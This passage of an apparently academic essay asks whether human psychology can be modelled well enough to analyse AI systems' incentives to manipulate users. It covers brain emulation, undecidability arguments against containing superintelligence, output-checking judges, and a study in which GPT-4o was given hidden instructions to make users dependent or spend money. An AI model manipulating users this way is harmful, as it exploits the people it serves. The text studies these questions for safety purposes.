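They were relying on scale separation, the idea that above some level of detail the larger patterns no longer depend on exactly what the smaller parts do. Lasers have this property, so an accurate simulation of a laser can leave out the individual atoms, but turbulent fluids don't. Nobody knows whether the brain has it, and there is some evidence that small disturbances matter, since stimulating individual neurons can influence an animal's decision about what it senses. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation would be infeasible if the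 brain lacked scale separation. The enormous table would still exist in that case, so scale separation affects how large a complete model must be, and therefore whether anyone could use one.

### From flies to people

So far, researchers have made real progress in mapping brains only with small animals. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes a complete map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, which Google and its partners published in September 2026. It is the largest brain map to date and covers roughly 166,000 neurons, while a human brain has about 100 billion. By 2025, the largest piece of human brain mapped in comparable detail was about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

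A wiring map also omits much of what determines how a brain responds. Zanichelli and colleagues list several factors whose importance is unsettled, including hormones, glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells) and the chemicals that adjust how neurons signal. No one has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once while capturing each neuron's individual signals. Recordings alone often cannot determine a model's parameters, for the same reason that click logs could not determine the recommender's diagram. Researchers have to intervene, for instance by switching particular neurons on or off, to learn what causes what.

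In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a virtual fly that finds food, cleans its antennae and eats. The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that a model of about 140,000 neurons steers a simulated body using a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from a fly's brain. The team set by hand how strongly these neurons affect movement. The model largely lacks learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger, which are among the reasons a real fly responds differently to the same taste on different days.

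Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, replied within weeks with what she called a digital sphinx. Her team connected a simulated worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body and trained an artificial neural network to turn the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that the combination walked, though its brain wasn't a fly's. A model can therefore reproduce familiar behaviour through the wrong causes. An analyst of manipulation can't rely on such a model, because a new trick may work through causes that the familiar behaviour didn't reveal.

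Brain mapping may still progress quickly. The Wellcome Trust estimated in 2023 that mapping a mouse brain would cost more than $7 billion and take up to 17 years. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* now estimates about $100 million and five years, and expects a human emulation within a few decades. But current mapping methods slice or chemically expand dead tissue, so they could not supply a model of a living user.

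### Davidson's argument about beliefs

The philosopher Donald Davidson doubted that any science of the mind could have laws like those of physics. In *Mental Events* (1970), he begins with cases in which the physical world affects the mind. For example, if a man sees that a ship is approaching, the ship's approach has caused him to believe that it is approaching. Davidson adds that whenever one event causes another, some strict law, one without exceptions, covers the two. He also holds that no strict law can predict or explain events described in mental terms.

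These claims seem to conflict, because a strict law must connect the ship and the belief, yet apparently none can. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism*, Davidson reconciles them by saying that the man's coming to believe in the ship is also a physical event, and that the strict law applies to it under its physical description. He called this position anomalous monism. It holds that everything mental is physical, but that no strict laws connect the mental and physical vocabularies.

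Davidson denies such laws because he thinks we attribute beliefs by a standard of good sense, and no comparable standard governs how we measure a neuron's voltage. Suppose a man says his bank is safe and then withdraws all his savings. He may have lied, changed his mind or wanted a car, and each explanation affects what else we take him to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Anomalous Monism* explains that, for Davidson, we must look for the interpretation that makes the man most consistent and most often right, judged by our own standards. New evidence can always lead us to revise that interpretation.

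Even if Davidson is right, his argument doesn't rule out the finite table. He held that mental features supervene on physical ones, meaning that two events with all the same physical properties also have all the same mental ones. A model that covers every physical state would therefore include every belief. His argument also applies only to states with content, such as beliefs, desires and intentions, so it allows for strict laws about pain and perhaps about other states without content.

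A causal influence diagram doesn't need strict laws to represent an effect, either. In *Are There Psychophysical Laws?*, McGinn distinguishes strict laws from generalisations that hold only with some probability or other things being equal. A diagram can use these looser generalisations because each node's function includes a random term.

Missing arrows are a bigger problem. When the designers of the language tutor leave out the arrow from political views to test results, they claim that those views never directly affect any pupil's results. If every generalisation about beliefs has exceptions, that one presumably does too. Davidson's argument therefore allows for a diagram that predicts people well, but it undermines the exceptionless claims an analyst needs to rule out an incentive.

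### Can anyone model a brain mathematically?

Jobst Landgrebe, a mathematician and biochemist, and the philosopher Barry Smith object to the physical model itself. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), they argue that AI cannot equal human intelligence because human intelligence depends on the brain and nervous system, which form a complex dynamic system. In their view, nobody can model such a system mathematically in a form that a computer could run. They later made the same point about the climate in *Reality cannot be turned into mathematics*.

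Their prediction about AI has fared badly. In the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), Smith accepted that machine learning could outperform people in confined settings with fixed rules, but AI systems have since succeeded far beyond such settings. However, nobody built these systems by modelling a brain, so their success doesn't refute the claim about modelling.

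In a review of the book, Simon (2023) lists seven features of a fully complex system in Landgrebe and Smith's sense. One is a steady supply of energy that generally keeps the system from settling into equilibrium. Another is chaos, in which small differences at the start may lead to large differences later. A third is that the boundary between the system and its surroundings keeps changing.

Chaos rules out exact long-range prediction. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that even three neurons can form a chaotic system, so an emulation and the original would eventually diverge. But brains are also noisy, and people still think coherently. If a model's errors are smaller than that noise, it predicts something the person might well have done. That is enough for incentive analysis, because expected utility depends on how likely each response is, not on which one occurs.

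But chaos also makes the diagram less useful. If almost any small disturbance can eventually change almost anything else in the brain, a complete diagram must include nearly every possible arrow, and the path criterion then flags nearly every feature.

Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that Landgrebe and Smith show only a practical impossibility with current mathematics, not a logical one. Saba, in *AI without Fear*, adds that people can build systems they cannot model mathematically, such as a program that changes its own behaviour as it runs. Saba is defending the possibility of AI, but the example also supports the case for a finite model, because the program is a finite text even if no formula predicts what it will do. Landgrebe and Smith therefore give good grounds for doubting that anyone will write down a complete model of a person, but they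 don't show that none exists.

### Where does a person end?

The shifting boundary also makes it unclear what the model should contain. People react differently to the same message when they are hungry or feverish, or when their friends have just read it aloud and laughed. Over the years, they also learn from their culture to be ashamed of new things and to trust new authorities. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that a model needs only the brain and some parts of the body, while Zanichelli and colleagues treat the question as open.

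Davidson was a semantic externalist, so he thought that what a belief is about depends partly on the believer's surroundings. On that view, a perfect scan of a brain might not be enough to determine what its owner believes, and a complete model might also have to include those surroundings.

The analyst can respond by modelling a larger region. For a 70-kilogram body inside a sphere with a radius of one metre, Bekenstein's limit is about $1.8 \times 10^{45}$ bits, only about 700 times the limit for the brain. Including other people and culture requires a larger region still, but it remains finite because no influence travels faster than light. Anything more than a light-hour away when an hour-long conversation starts cannot affect the person before the conversation ends.

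Cultural change doesn't make the finite table incomplete either, because the table already includes states that nobody has yet been in. It can make a coarser model incomplete. An analyst in 1990 might have included a node for trust in newspapers but would not have included one for trust in chatbots, although human brains were already capable of it.

With the larger boundary, the model must cover the person and everyone that person might hear from, including the AI system and the analysts. If either acts on the model's predictions, that may change what the model was supposed to predict, which raises the problem of self-reference.

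### A perfect emulation without labels

Suppose someone had a perfect emulation of a gambler and could try any message on it. The emulation would show how likely each message was to produce another bet, which would make it an excellent test bed. But it would not show which pattern of activity was the belief that the gambler's luck was about to turn, or whether a message had bypassed the gambler's judgement. Sandberg and Bostrom present it as an advantage of emulation that the builders need to know only the parts and the local rules by which they change. They think it entirely possible to know all this without understanding how the parts produce intelligence.

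The path criterion would not supply the missing labels either. In a diagram with a node for every neuron, a message enters through the eyes, spreads through much of the brain and moves the hand that places the bet. A large share of the neurons therefore lie on a path from the message to the casino's income. An honest warning about the odds and a lie about them can pass through many of the same cells, so the criterion raises almost as many alarms with the most detailed diagram as with the single node $H$. To tell the warning from the lie, the analyst needs features at some level between single neurons and $H$, such as beliefs, fears and trust.

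Causal abstraction is the mapping of many detailed variables onto a few coarse ones in a way that preserves causes and effects. Let $x$ be a detailed state and let $\tau(x)$ be the coarse value that it counts as. Countless patterns of neural activity, for example, might all count as "trusts the tutor". Changing the coarse variable has a definite effect on an outcome $Z$ only if

$$P(Z \mid \mathrm{do}(x)) = P(Z \mid \mathrm{do}(x')) \quad \text{whenever } \tau(x) = \tau(x').$$

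Here $\mathrm{do}(x)$ means that someone puts the system into state $x$ instead of finding it there. In words, every way of producing the same coarse value must have the same effect on the outcome.

### The cholesterol example

Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, show what happens when that condition fails. They imagine researchers who measure total cholesterol without knowing that it has two components, HDL, which in the example protects against heart disease, and LDL, which causes it. These are the example's invented risks:

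| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

In the imagined population, 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently of each other. The average risk among people with medium total cholesterol is about 0.61. That figure is wrong for every treatment that brings a patient to the medium level, because the risk afterwards is 0.1 if HDL is the high component and 0.8 if LDL is. Spirtes and Scheines call such a treatment an ambiguous manipulation, using "manipulation" in the statistical sense of setting a variable's value.

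A randomised trial would not expose the problem, because the results for one drug would not show that a different drug could reach the same total and have the opposite effect. The same could happen in psychology. An experiment might find that raising people's trust in a tutor helps them learn, because the experimenters raised it by making the tutor more accurate. An AI tutor could raise trust just as much through flattery, and the experiment would not show how that affects learning.

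Spirtes and Scheines then change the numbers so that heart disease depends only on total cholesterol, with risks of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8 at the low, medium and high levels. Total cholesterol is now a sound variable for predicting heart disease, because both ways of reaching the medium level give a risk of 0.3. It is still unsound for predicting another disease in the example, which HDL alone causes. The risk of that disease is 0.9 with high HDL and 0.2 with low HDL.

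A feature can therefore be detailed enough to predict a system's score but too coarse to reveal harm. Suppose pupils renew their subscriptions to the tutor whenever they trust it, whether for its accuracy or its flattery. A single node for trust then predicts renewals perfectly, and no amount of renewal data gives the analyst a reason to split it by the reason for trust. But only pupils who trust the tutor because it flatters them are likely to believe its mistakes.

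If a person has finitely many states, and so finitely many possible changes of state, there are only finitely many ways to group them. Any grouping that separates influence that bypasses judgement from influence that respects it is among these. But even ten states allow 115,975 groupings, and physics doesn't determine which one to use, so the analyst has to decide what counts as bypassing someone's judgement.

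According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, a similar question lies behind Davidson's claims about mental causes, namely how far we must use our own, perhaps parochial, standards of rationality to explain what other people do. Two analysts might disagree about whether an appeal to family loyalty engages a person's judgement or bypasses it. They could then draw different diagrams from the same perfect emulation, and no further fact about the neurons would show which of them was right.

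## Do self-reference and undecidability rule out a complete analysis?

A model that covers everyone a person might hear from also covers whoever announces the model's predictions. People sometimes respond to a prediction by doing something else, and some philosophers have concluded that no model, however detailed, could predict all their choices. Some computer scientists have concluded from a related theorem about computer programs that no procedure can reliably tell whether a powerful AI system will do harm. If either conclusion applied to incentive analysis, a better model of psychology would not make the analysis complete.

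### Doing the opposite

In 1960 Donald MacKay, a physicist who studied the brain, argued that a free choice is logically indeterminate. Suppose a scientist has a full account of your brain and works out that you will choose porridge over prunes. Believing this would change your brain, so the account would no longer describe it. The prediction can still be right if the scientist keeps it from you, but MacKay held that you are not bound to believe it until you have made up your mind. A prediction that you will sneeze is different, because you can believe it and still sneeze.

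Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argues that keeping a prediction secret does not always stop the person it concerns from defeating it. He imagines an avoider, who cares more about surprising the predictor than about which option they choose. The avoider knows everything the predictor knows and has time to work out what follows from it. Suppose this information implied that the avoider would pick the first option. The avoider would work that out too and pick another, so the information would have implied something false. True information therefore cannot imply any prediction of the avoider's choice.

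Scriven's argument doesn't depend on a special human freedom, since anyone could program a computer to behave like the avoider. It also allows the choice to have causes that someone could trace afterwards.

### Who finishes the calculation?

The philosopher David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson replied in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966). They accept that both sides might have perfect information and never make a mistake, but object that Scriven's argument also requires both sides to have time to finish their calculations. The predictor has to work out what the avoider will do, including any calculation the avoider makes, and the avoider has to repeat the predictor's calculation. Each side's task therefore grows with the other's.

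As a simple illustration, suppose each side can finish only if it can do more steps than the other. A predictor with 1,000 steps can finish against an avoider with 600. The avoider runs out of steps before learning the prediction, and the prediction comes true. If the numbers are reversed, the predictor runs out of steps and has to guess. Scriven's argument works only if both can finish, which no pair of numbers allows. Lewis and Richardson call this hidden assumption the Compatibility Premise and see no reason to accept it.

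Without the Compatibility Premise, for any given avoider there is a possible predictor who could predict them, and for any given predictor there is a possible avoider who could escape them. Scriven needs a single avoider who could escape every predictor. An avoider who could calculate for as long as necessary might manage this, but then a predictor could have unlimited time too. If the premise is false, both would calculate forever, and Lewis and Richardson deny that this is possible even in principle.

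Their reply works only when the avoider has to calculate the prediction. If the predictor announces it, the avoider can contradict it without calculating anything.

### Unpredictable but easy to steer

If someone always turns the opposite way from the one announced to them, no announcement of their turn will come true. A model of this person can still be complete, because it only has to give their response to each message. They turn right when told "left" and left when told "right". The finite table of states and messages in the previous section has this form.

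This person is also very easy to manipulate. A system that earns its score when they turn right only has to tell them they will turn left. In the diagram, a path runs from the system's message to the person's belief about what the system expects, then to the turn and the score. The path criterion flags that belief even though the system can never announce a true prediction of the turn.

People can also make themselves hard to predict by tossing a coin, as Scriven recommends when an avoider cannot work out the prediction. The random terms in the diagram allow for this. If a message raises the chance of a purchase from 10% to 20%, a system scored on purchases gains from sending it, even though nobody can predict which customers will buy.

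### Forecasts that allow for their own effects

An announced forecast can still come true if the forecaster allows for people's reactions to it. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that published economic forecasts would invalidate themselves. Herbert Simon answered in 1954 that a correct public forecast of an election is possible in principle. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) gave the same answer for prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*.

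Suppose a published forecast that a candidate will win a share $p$ of the vote produces an actual share of

$$R(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p.$$

Some voters like to back a winner, so a higher forecast raises the vote. If a forecast of $p$ produces a vote of $0.3 + 0.5p$, then a forecast of 50% produces a vote of 55%, and a forecast of 55% produces 57.5%. The forecast comes true when $p = 0.3 + 0.5p$, which gives $p = 0.6$, or 60%. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point.

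The same approach works for any continuous response, meaning one without jumps. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) explains the proof with a drawing. The horizontal axis shows the forecast and the vertical axis shows the outcome, both from 0 to 1. The forecast is correct wherever the response curve meets the diagonal. The curve starts on or above the diagonal at $p = 0$ and ends on or below it at $p = 1$, so anyone drawing it without lifting the pencil must touch the diagonal somewhere.

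Someone who always does the opposite of what is forecast breaks the continuity that this proof needs. Suppose a guest goes to a party whenever the announced chance that they will go is below 50%, and otherwise stays home. Then $R(p) = 1$ for every forecast below 0.5 and $R(p) = 0$ for every other forecast. The curve jumps from above the diagonal to below it without touching it, so no forecast is correct.

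Scriven thinks elections can also produce such jumps. Suppose 54% of voters support a candidate, but 6% of the electorate will switch away if a forecast shows the candidate winning. A forecast above 50% then produces a vote of 48%, and any other forecast produces 54%, so every forecast is wrong. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports the view that real social reactions are seldom continuous enough for the theorem to apply. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

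Forecasters can deal with the jumps by choosing among forecasts at random. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that they can efficiently learn to make forecasts that match outcomes on average, however abruptly people react. For the party guest, the forecaster could toss a coin and announce either 49% or 51%. The guest attends whenever the forecast is 49% and stays at home whenever it is 51%. Over many parties, the forecasts average 50% and the guest attends half the time, so the forecasts are accurate when nearby ones are grouped together.

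These forecasts are of little use because they predict the guest's behaviour no better than a coin toss. Perdomo shows that forecasts can pass very demanding tests of this kind and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) discusses how a system scored on accuracy may also favour one forecast when several would come true. The system's answer then helps determine what happens.

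### Can a reader falsify the diagram?

An incentive verdict is about which paths exist, so it can remain correct after many changes in behaviour that would make a forecast wrong. If users read that a recommender profits from making them angry, some may become harder to provoke. Their anger may then bring in fewer clicks, but as long as it can still affect clicks, the path remains and the verdict is unchanged.

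However, publishing a diagram can create an influence that the diagram leaves out. The designers of the language tutor drew no arrow from a pupil's political views to their test results. A pupil who reads the diagram and resents the claim that their views don't affect their results could fail a test on purpose after a reading passage they disagree with. Their views would then affect their results, so the tutor could gain by changing those views, which the published diagram would wrongly rule out.

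The designers can avoid this problem by drawing the arrow from the start. An arrow means only that an effect is possible, so a pupil cannot falsify it by ignoring politics during tests. If the designers draw every arrow that a stubborn reader could create, self-reference can no longer make the diagram false. But a determined person can let almost any belief or feeling influence a response that counts towards the score, so the detailed diagram would then flag nearly as much as the single node $H$ does.

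Some arrows are correctly left out of the diagram no matter how its readers react. For example, in the theorem-proving system with the tamper-proof checker, users' reactions to the published diagram don't affect the score.

### No general test for harm

The second argument starts from the system's program. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a procedure existed, a program could apply it to its own code and then do the opposite, running forever if the answer was "stops" and stopping if the answer was "runs forever". This program resembles Scriven's avoider, but Lewis and Richardson's reply doesn't work here. Turing's idealised computers have unlimited time and memory, and the procedure must by definition finish, so the program can always wait for its answer.

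*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) shows that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will harm people. The proof takes any program $T$ and builds a new program that first runs $T$ in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program causes harm exactly when $T$ stops, so a perfect test for harm would also reveal whether $T$ stops. Turing showed that no procedure can do this for every program.

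Henry Gordon Rice had proved a much broader result in 1953. Rice's theorem concerns properties of what a program does, not how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. "Never manipulates its user" is a property of this kind, provided someone can define it precisely.

Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program and would take the state of the world as its input. They conclude that nobody can compute a strategy that blocks the machine exactly when it would do harm. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI* similarly draws on Turing and Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to argue that sufficiently powerful AI systems will be unpredictable.

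But Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate methods could make the error rate as small as one likes, though never zero. In the 2016 preprint of *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, they note that people already run billions of programs without a formal guarantee of safety and are confident enough for practical purposes. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that this confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

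### Choosing a program that people can analyse

Rice's theorem applies to procedures that must work for every program, but a developer needs to analyze only one. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) made this point in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Likewise, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict. Engineers can also write code with verification in mind and design an AI system so that it does not run arbitrary programs.

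Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply. They argue that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those used in train scheduling, and that problems like epidemics and climate change need machines without those restrictions. CSER answers that these problems are not arbitrary, so solving them doesn't require running arbitrary programs. That seems logically right. Still, the restriction would limit an AI agent that solves problems by writing and running new programs, which could make it less useful.

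*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes building systems from components with proven properties and making sure that every system stops. An ordinary neural network always stops because it performs a fixed number of operations for each input. If its inputs are $L$ bits long, there are $2^L$ of them, and a checker could in principle try them all, so the question is decidable. But for a message of 125 characters at 8 bits each, there are $2^{1000}$, or about $10^{301}$, possible inputs, which is too many for anyone to check.

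Melo and colleagues therefore suggest checking each output as the system produces it. A second program, which they call the judge function, approves the output or replaces it with a safe one. They recognise that the main difficulty is defining the judge. To block manipulation, the judge has to identify which messages manipulate people, so it needs the same model of human psychology that the incentive analysis lacked.

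Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that it is not enough for a check to eventually stop. Checking one fixed finite system is decidable, but the hardest cases are PSPACE-hard, and no efficient general method is known for problems in that class. Gumbau Mezquita says that if the complexity classes P and PSPACE differ, some cases allow no method faster than exponential time. That does not follow, because the assumption rules out methods whose running time grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, and other growth rates lie between those and exponential time.

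He also shows that checking a property across all finite systems at once is undecidable, but this result depends on there being no upper limit on their size. The amount a human brain can hold is physically limited, so a check across all possible human brains would involve a finite, though enormous, number of cases.

His strongest objection concerns systems that rewrite themselves. He proves that, for a broad class of them, no algorithm can always decide in advance whether a safety property will survive the next modification. An incentive verdict survives modification better than most safety properties because it depends on what determines the score, not on the policy the system has learned. The verdict still holds if the modification leaves the objective and its links to the world unchanged, but the analyst has to start again if the system can rewrite its objective.

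### Finding a path is easier than predicting behaviour

Once an analyst has a finite diagram, a computer can apply the path criterion quickly. It follows the arrows forward from the decision and backward from utility, and any feature it reaches both ways lies on a path between them. A diagram with 1,000 nodes has at most 499,500 arrows, because the arrows never form a loop.

The path criterion doesn't conflict with Rice's theorem. The theorem rules out a procedure that always gives a correct yes-or-no answer. It allows one that, like the path criterion, clears a program only when it can find no possible route to the harm and flags every other program.

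Undecidability can still affect how accurately the analyst draws the arrows. Suppose a recommender's code runs some program $T$ and, if $T$ ever stops, adds the user's mood to the score. Whether mood affects the score depends on whether $T$ stops, and no procedure can decide that for every $T$. But the analyst can draw the arrow simply because the code for the score mentions mood. If $T$ never stops, the arrow is a false alarm, which the designers can remove by deleting that part of the code.

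For the arrows inside the human model, the analyst has no code to search and must rely on evidence about how people behave.

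## How much of human behaviour do today's models capture?

Psychologists and economists have tested many models of how people choose, and an analyst could use the best of them to decide which arrows to draw. How much these models help depends on how much behaviour they capture. Some behaviour varies too much for any model to predict, so raw accuracy alone isn't enough to measure this.

### A score for predictive models

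A forecaster who is right 55% of the time has done strikingly well at predicting a stock's next move but very badly at predicting the movement of the Earth. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, use this contrast to argue for comparing a model's error with the lowest error that anyone could reach from the same information. They call the result the model's completeness. Because it concerns predictions and not influence routes, we can call it the completeness score:

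$$\text{completeness score} = \frac{E_{\text{naive}} - E_{\text{model}}}{E_{\text{naive}} - E_{\text{best}}}$$

Each $E$ is an average error. The naive rule might be to guess at random. If the naive rule has an error of 0.25, the model 0.10 and the best possible rule 0.08, the model removes 0.15 of the 0.17 that any rule could remove, so it scores 88%.

Fudenberg and colleagues estimate the best possible error with a lookup table, which predicts the average or most common response that people gave to each situation in earlier data. The table works only if the data include many responses to exactly the same situation. They used three kinds of experiment. Students in Zurich named the smallest sure payment they would accept in place of each of 50 lotteries. Other people chose a move in a game they had not seen before. A third group made up sequences of eight coin flips that were supposed to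 look random, and the models predicted the eighth flip from the first seven.

| Task | Naive error | Model error | Best error | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valuing lotteries | 103.81 | 67.38 | 65.58 | 95% |
| Games with one standout move | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 97% |
| Games with no plainly inferior move | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 68% |
| Imitating coin flips | 0.25 | 0.2492 | 0.2441 | 14% |

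The lottery model is cumulative prospect theory, in which people distort probabilities and may value gains and losses differently. A single model covers both sets of games and assumes that players differ in how many steps they reason about each other. In the games with a standout move, it was wrong 28% of the time but still scored 97% for completeness, because people's choices varied too much for any rule to do much better. Its score fell to 68% on the other games, so a completeness score describes a model's performance only in the situations that researchers sampled.

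The score also depends on the list of features. The lottery model and its lookup table used only the prizes and their probabilities. When Fudenberg and colleagues sorted people into three groups by their answers to five other lotteries, the lowest achievable error fell from about 66 to about 55. The 95% score could not reflect this room for improvement, because neither the model nor the table included information about who was choosing. Even a score of 100% would mean only that nobody could predict better from the listed features, so a mental feature missing from the list would not lower it.

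A model can also score well because it is flexible enough to fit almost any pattern. Fudenberg and colleagues could not tell whether this was true of prospect theory. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) extends the measure to penalise such flexibility by scoring a theory on all the predictions it allows, not only the one that fits best.

### Centaur

Most of these models cover a single kind of task. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built a much broader one called Centaur. They started with Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, and trained it further on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. Each transcript gives the instructions and then what one participant saw and chose at every step, and Centaur predicts the participant's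 next choice.

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. They measured its error by negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model gives more probability to what people actually did. Centaur averaged 0.44 and the specialised psychological models averaged 0.56. These scores correspond to a typical probability for people's choices of roughly 64% for Centaur and 57% for the specialised models. Centaur had lower error in all but one of the experiments compared.

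Centaur also predicted people's behaviour in tasks it was not trained on. In one, people chose among three slot machines. Centaur's training data included versions with two machines and with more than three, but none with exactly three. Centaur assigned people's choices a typical probability of about 66%. A specialised model fitted to the two-machine version assigned them about 38%, barely better than the 33% expected from random guessing.

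Researchers have since used Centaur as a stand-in for people. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (Jagadish, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that design experiments on choices between options with several attributes, run them on Centaur, and use the results to improve their theories. The resulting theories predicted ten experiments on real people better than the standard theories did, and only theories developed by running the same procedure on people rivalled them. For this kind of choice, at least, Centaur had captured regularities that the standard theories missed.

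*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) finds that a larger model would not improve predictions in experiments like those in the training data. It proposes using such models to estimate how predictable the behaviour in an experiment is. That would help where a lookup table is impractical, but the estimate could be too low. If the model fails to capture some regularity in people's choices, a theory that misses the same regularity could seem to explain everything predictable about them.

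Centaur's critics doubt that it predicts people for the right reasons. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took the four tasks that Centaur predicted best and removed the instructions. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four. It also beat them when Liu and Ding replaced the instructions with an order to press J every time. The participants had never seen that order, so a model that followed it would have predicted their choices badly. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial patterns, such as whether a participant tends to repeat or alternate responses. Centaur predicted better with the real instructions, though, so it doesn't ignore them entirely.

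A model that extrapolates from someone's earlier choices can predict well until a message changes how that person chooses. This is a serious weakness for studying manipulation, because a manipulative message often works through its content.

Critics quoted by Science (2025) also note that Centaur recalls more digits and reacts faster than people can. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that a match between outputs doesn't show a match between the processes behind them. Centaur could therefore mislead an analyst by matching human behaviour through a different process, like the virtual fly that walked using a worm's nervous system.

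Centaur's training data also lack much of what an analyst of manipulation would want. Binz and colleagues say that the data mostly cover learning and decision-making, and hope to add social psychology later. The data include little about differences between individuals and come disproportionately from Western, educated and rich populations.

### Can a model predict whose beliefs will change?

Researchers have tried to model individuals with "digital twins", which are language models set up to answer as a particular person would. Twin-2K-500, a data set for building them, contains the answers of more than 2,000 people to over 500 questions. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) identifies five main distortions in these twins. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) argues that describing a person in more detail does not make the model faithful to that person.

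Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, tested prediction in conversations designed to manipulate people. Their data set, PUPPET, covers 1,035 people in the United States and Britain. Each person picked an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging five to ten messages with GPT-4o. In some conversations, GPT-4o had hidden instructions to pursue a harmful aim, such as making the user dependent on it or getting them to spend money. In others, it had a hidden but helpful aim, or no hidden aim.

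Shen and colleagues gave four language models the transcript of each conversation and the person's first rating, and asked them to predict the second. The correlation between predicted and actual change ranged from 0.38 to 0.46, so the models could partly predict whose beliefs would move and in which direction. They were much worse at predicting how far. People's ratings moved by just under 16 points on average, so always predicting no change would have produced an average error of the same size. The average error was 14.3 points for GPT-4o, about 16 for two other models, and 16.6 for Llama 3.1 70B. All four models are now old, and current ones may do better.

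Adding each user's demographic details and personality scores made little difference. GPT-4o's correlation fell from 0.460 to 0.453, while DeepSeek-V3.1's improved the most, from 0.384 to 0.424.

Shen and colleagues also tried several existing methods for detecting manipulative or persuasive language. Only one, a rating of overall persuasiveness, correlated significantly with how far beliefs moved, and the correlation was just 0.14. A conversation can therefore contain obvious manipulation tactics without changing anyone's mind, and these methods can miss conversations that do change minds.

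The predictions correlated best with actual change when GPT-4o had the user's profile and a harmful aim, and worst when it had the profile and a helpful aim. Shen and colleagues suggest that belief change is easier to predict when the persuasion is more overt. If so, subtle manipulation would be harder to predict than the averages imply. But the evidence for this explanation is thin, because for three of the four models the average size of the errors did not differ significantly between conditions.

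Nobody can calculate a completeness score for these predictions with a lookup table, because no two conversations are the same. The correlation of 0.46 could be close to the best achievable from a transcript, or far below it. The study also measured beliefs only right after the conversation, so it doesn't show how well models would predict lasting changes.

### The same behaviour, different preferences

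*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that even if a future model predicted everything a person does, we could not tell from that alone which actions reflect the person's preferences and which reflect their biases.

One model represents a person with two functions. The reward function $R$ gives the value the person places on each action in each situation. The planner $p$ turns those values into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. Together they produce the person's policy $\pi$, so $p(R) = \pi$. An observer who knows $\pi$ perfectly still has to work out $p$ and $R$.

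Take a gambler who places another bet after a casino's chatbot tells them that they are due a win. Several explanations fit:

| What the gambler wants | How the gambler chooses | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| To keep their money | Sensibly, except for misjudging the odds after such messages | Bets |
| To bet | Always takes the option they want most | Bets |
| Not to bet | Always takes the option they want least | Bets |
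| Nothing | Follows fixed habits | Bets |

Watching the gambler for longer doesn't help, because someone could extend each of the last three explanations to cover everything the gambler does by defining the wants or habits to match the behaviour.

Scientists usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. The last three explanations need little more than a program for the gambler's behaviour, so they are nearly as short as any explanation can be. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, based on informal arguments, that the sensible explanation is longer because it also has to specify each bias. For example, people will pay more for a product after thinking of an irrelevant high number, and this effect seems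 to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, so a full account of biases would have to give the size of the effect in each case.

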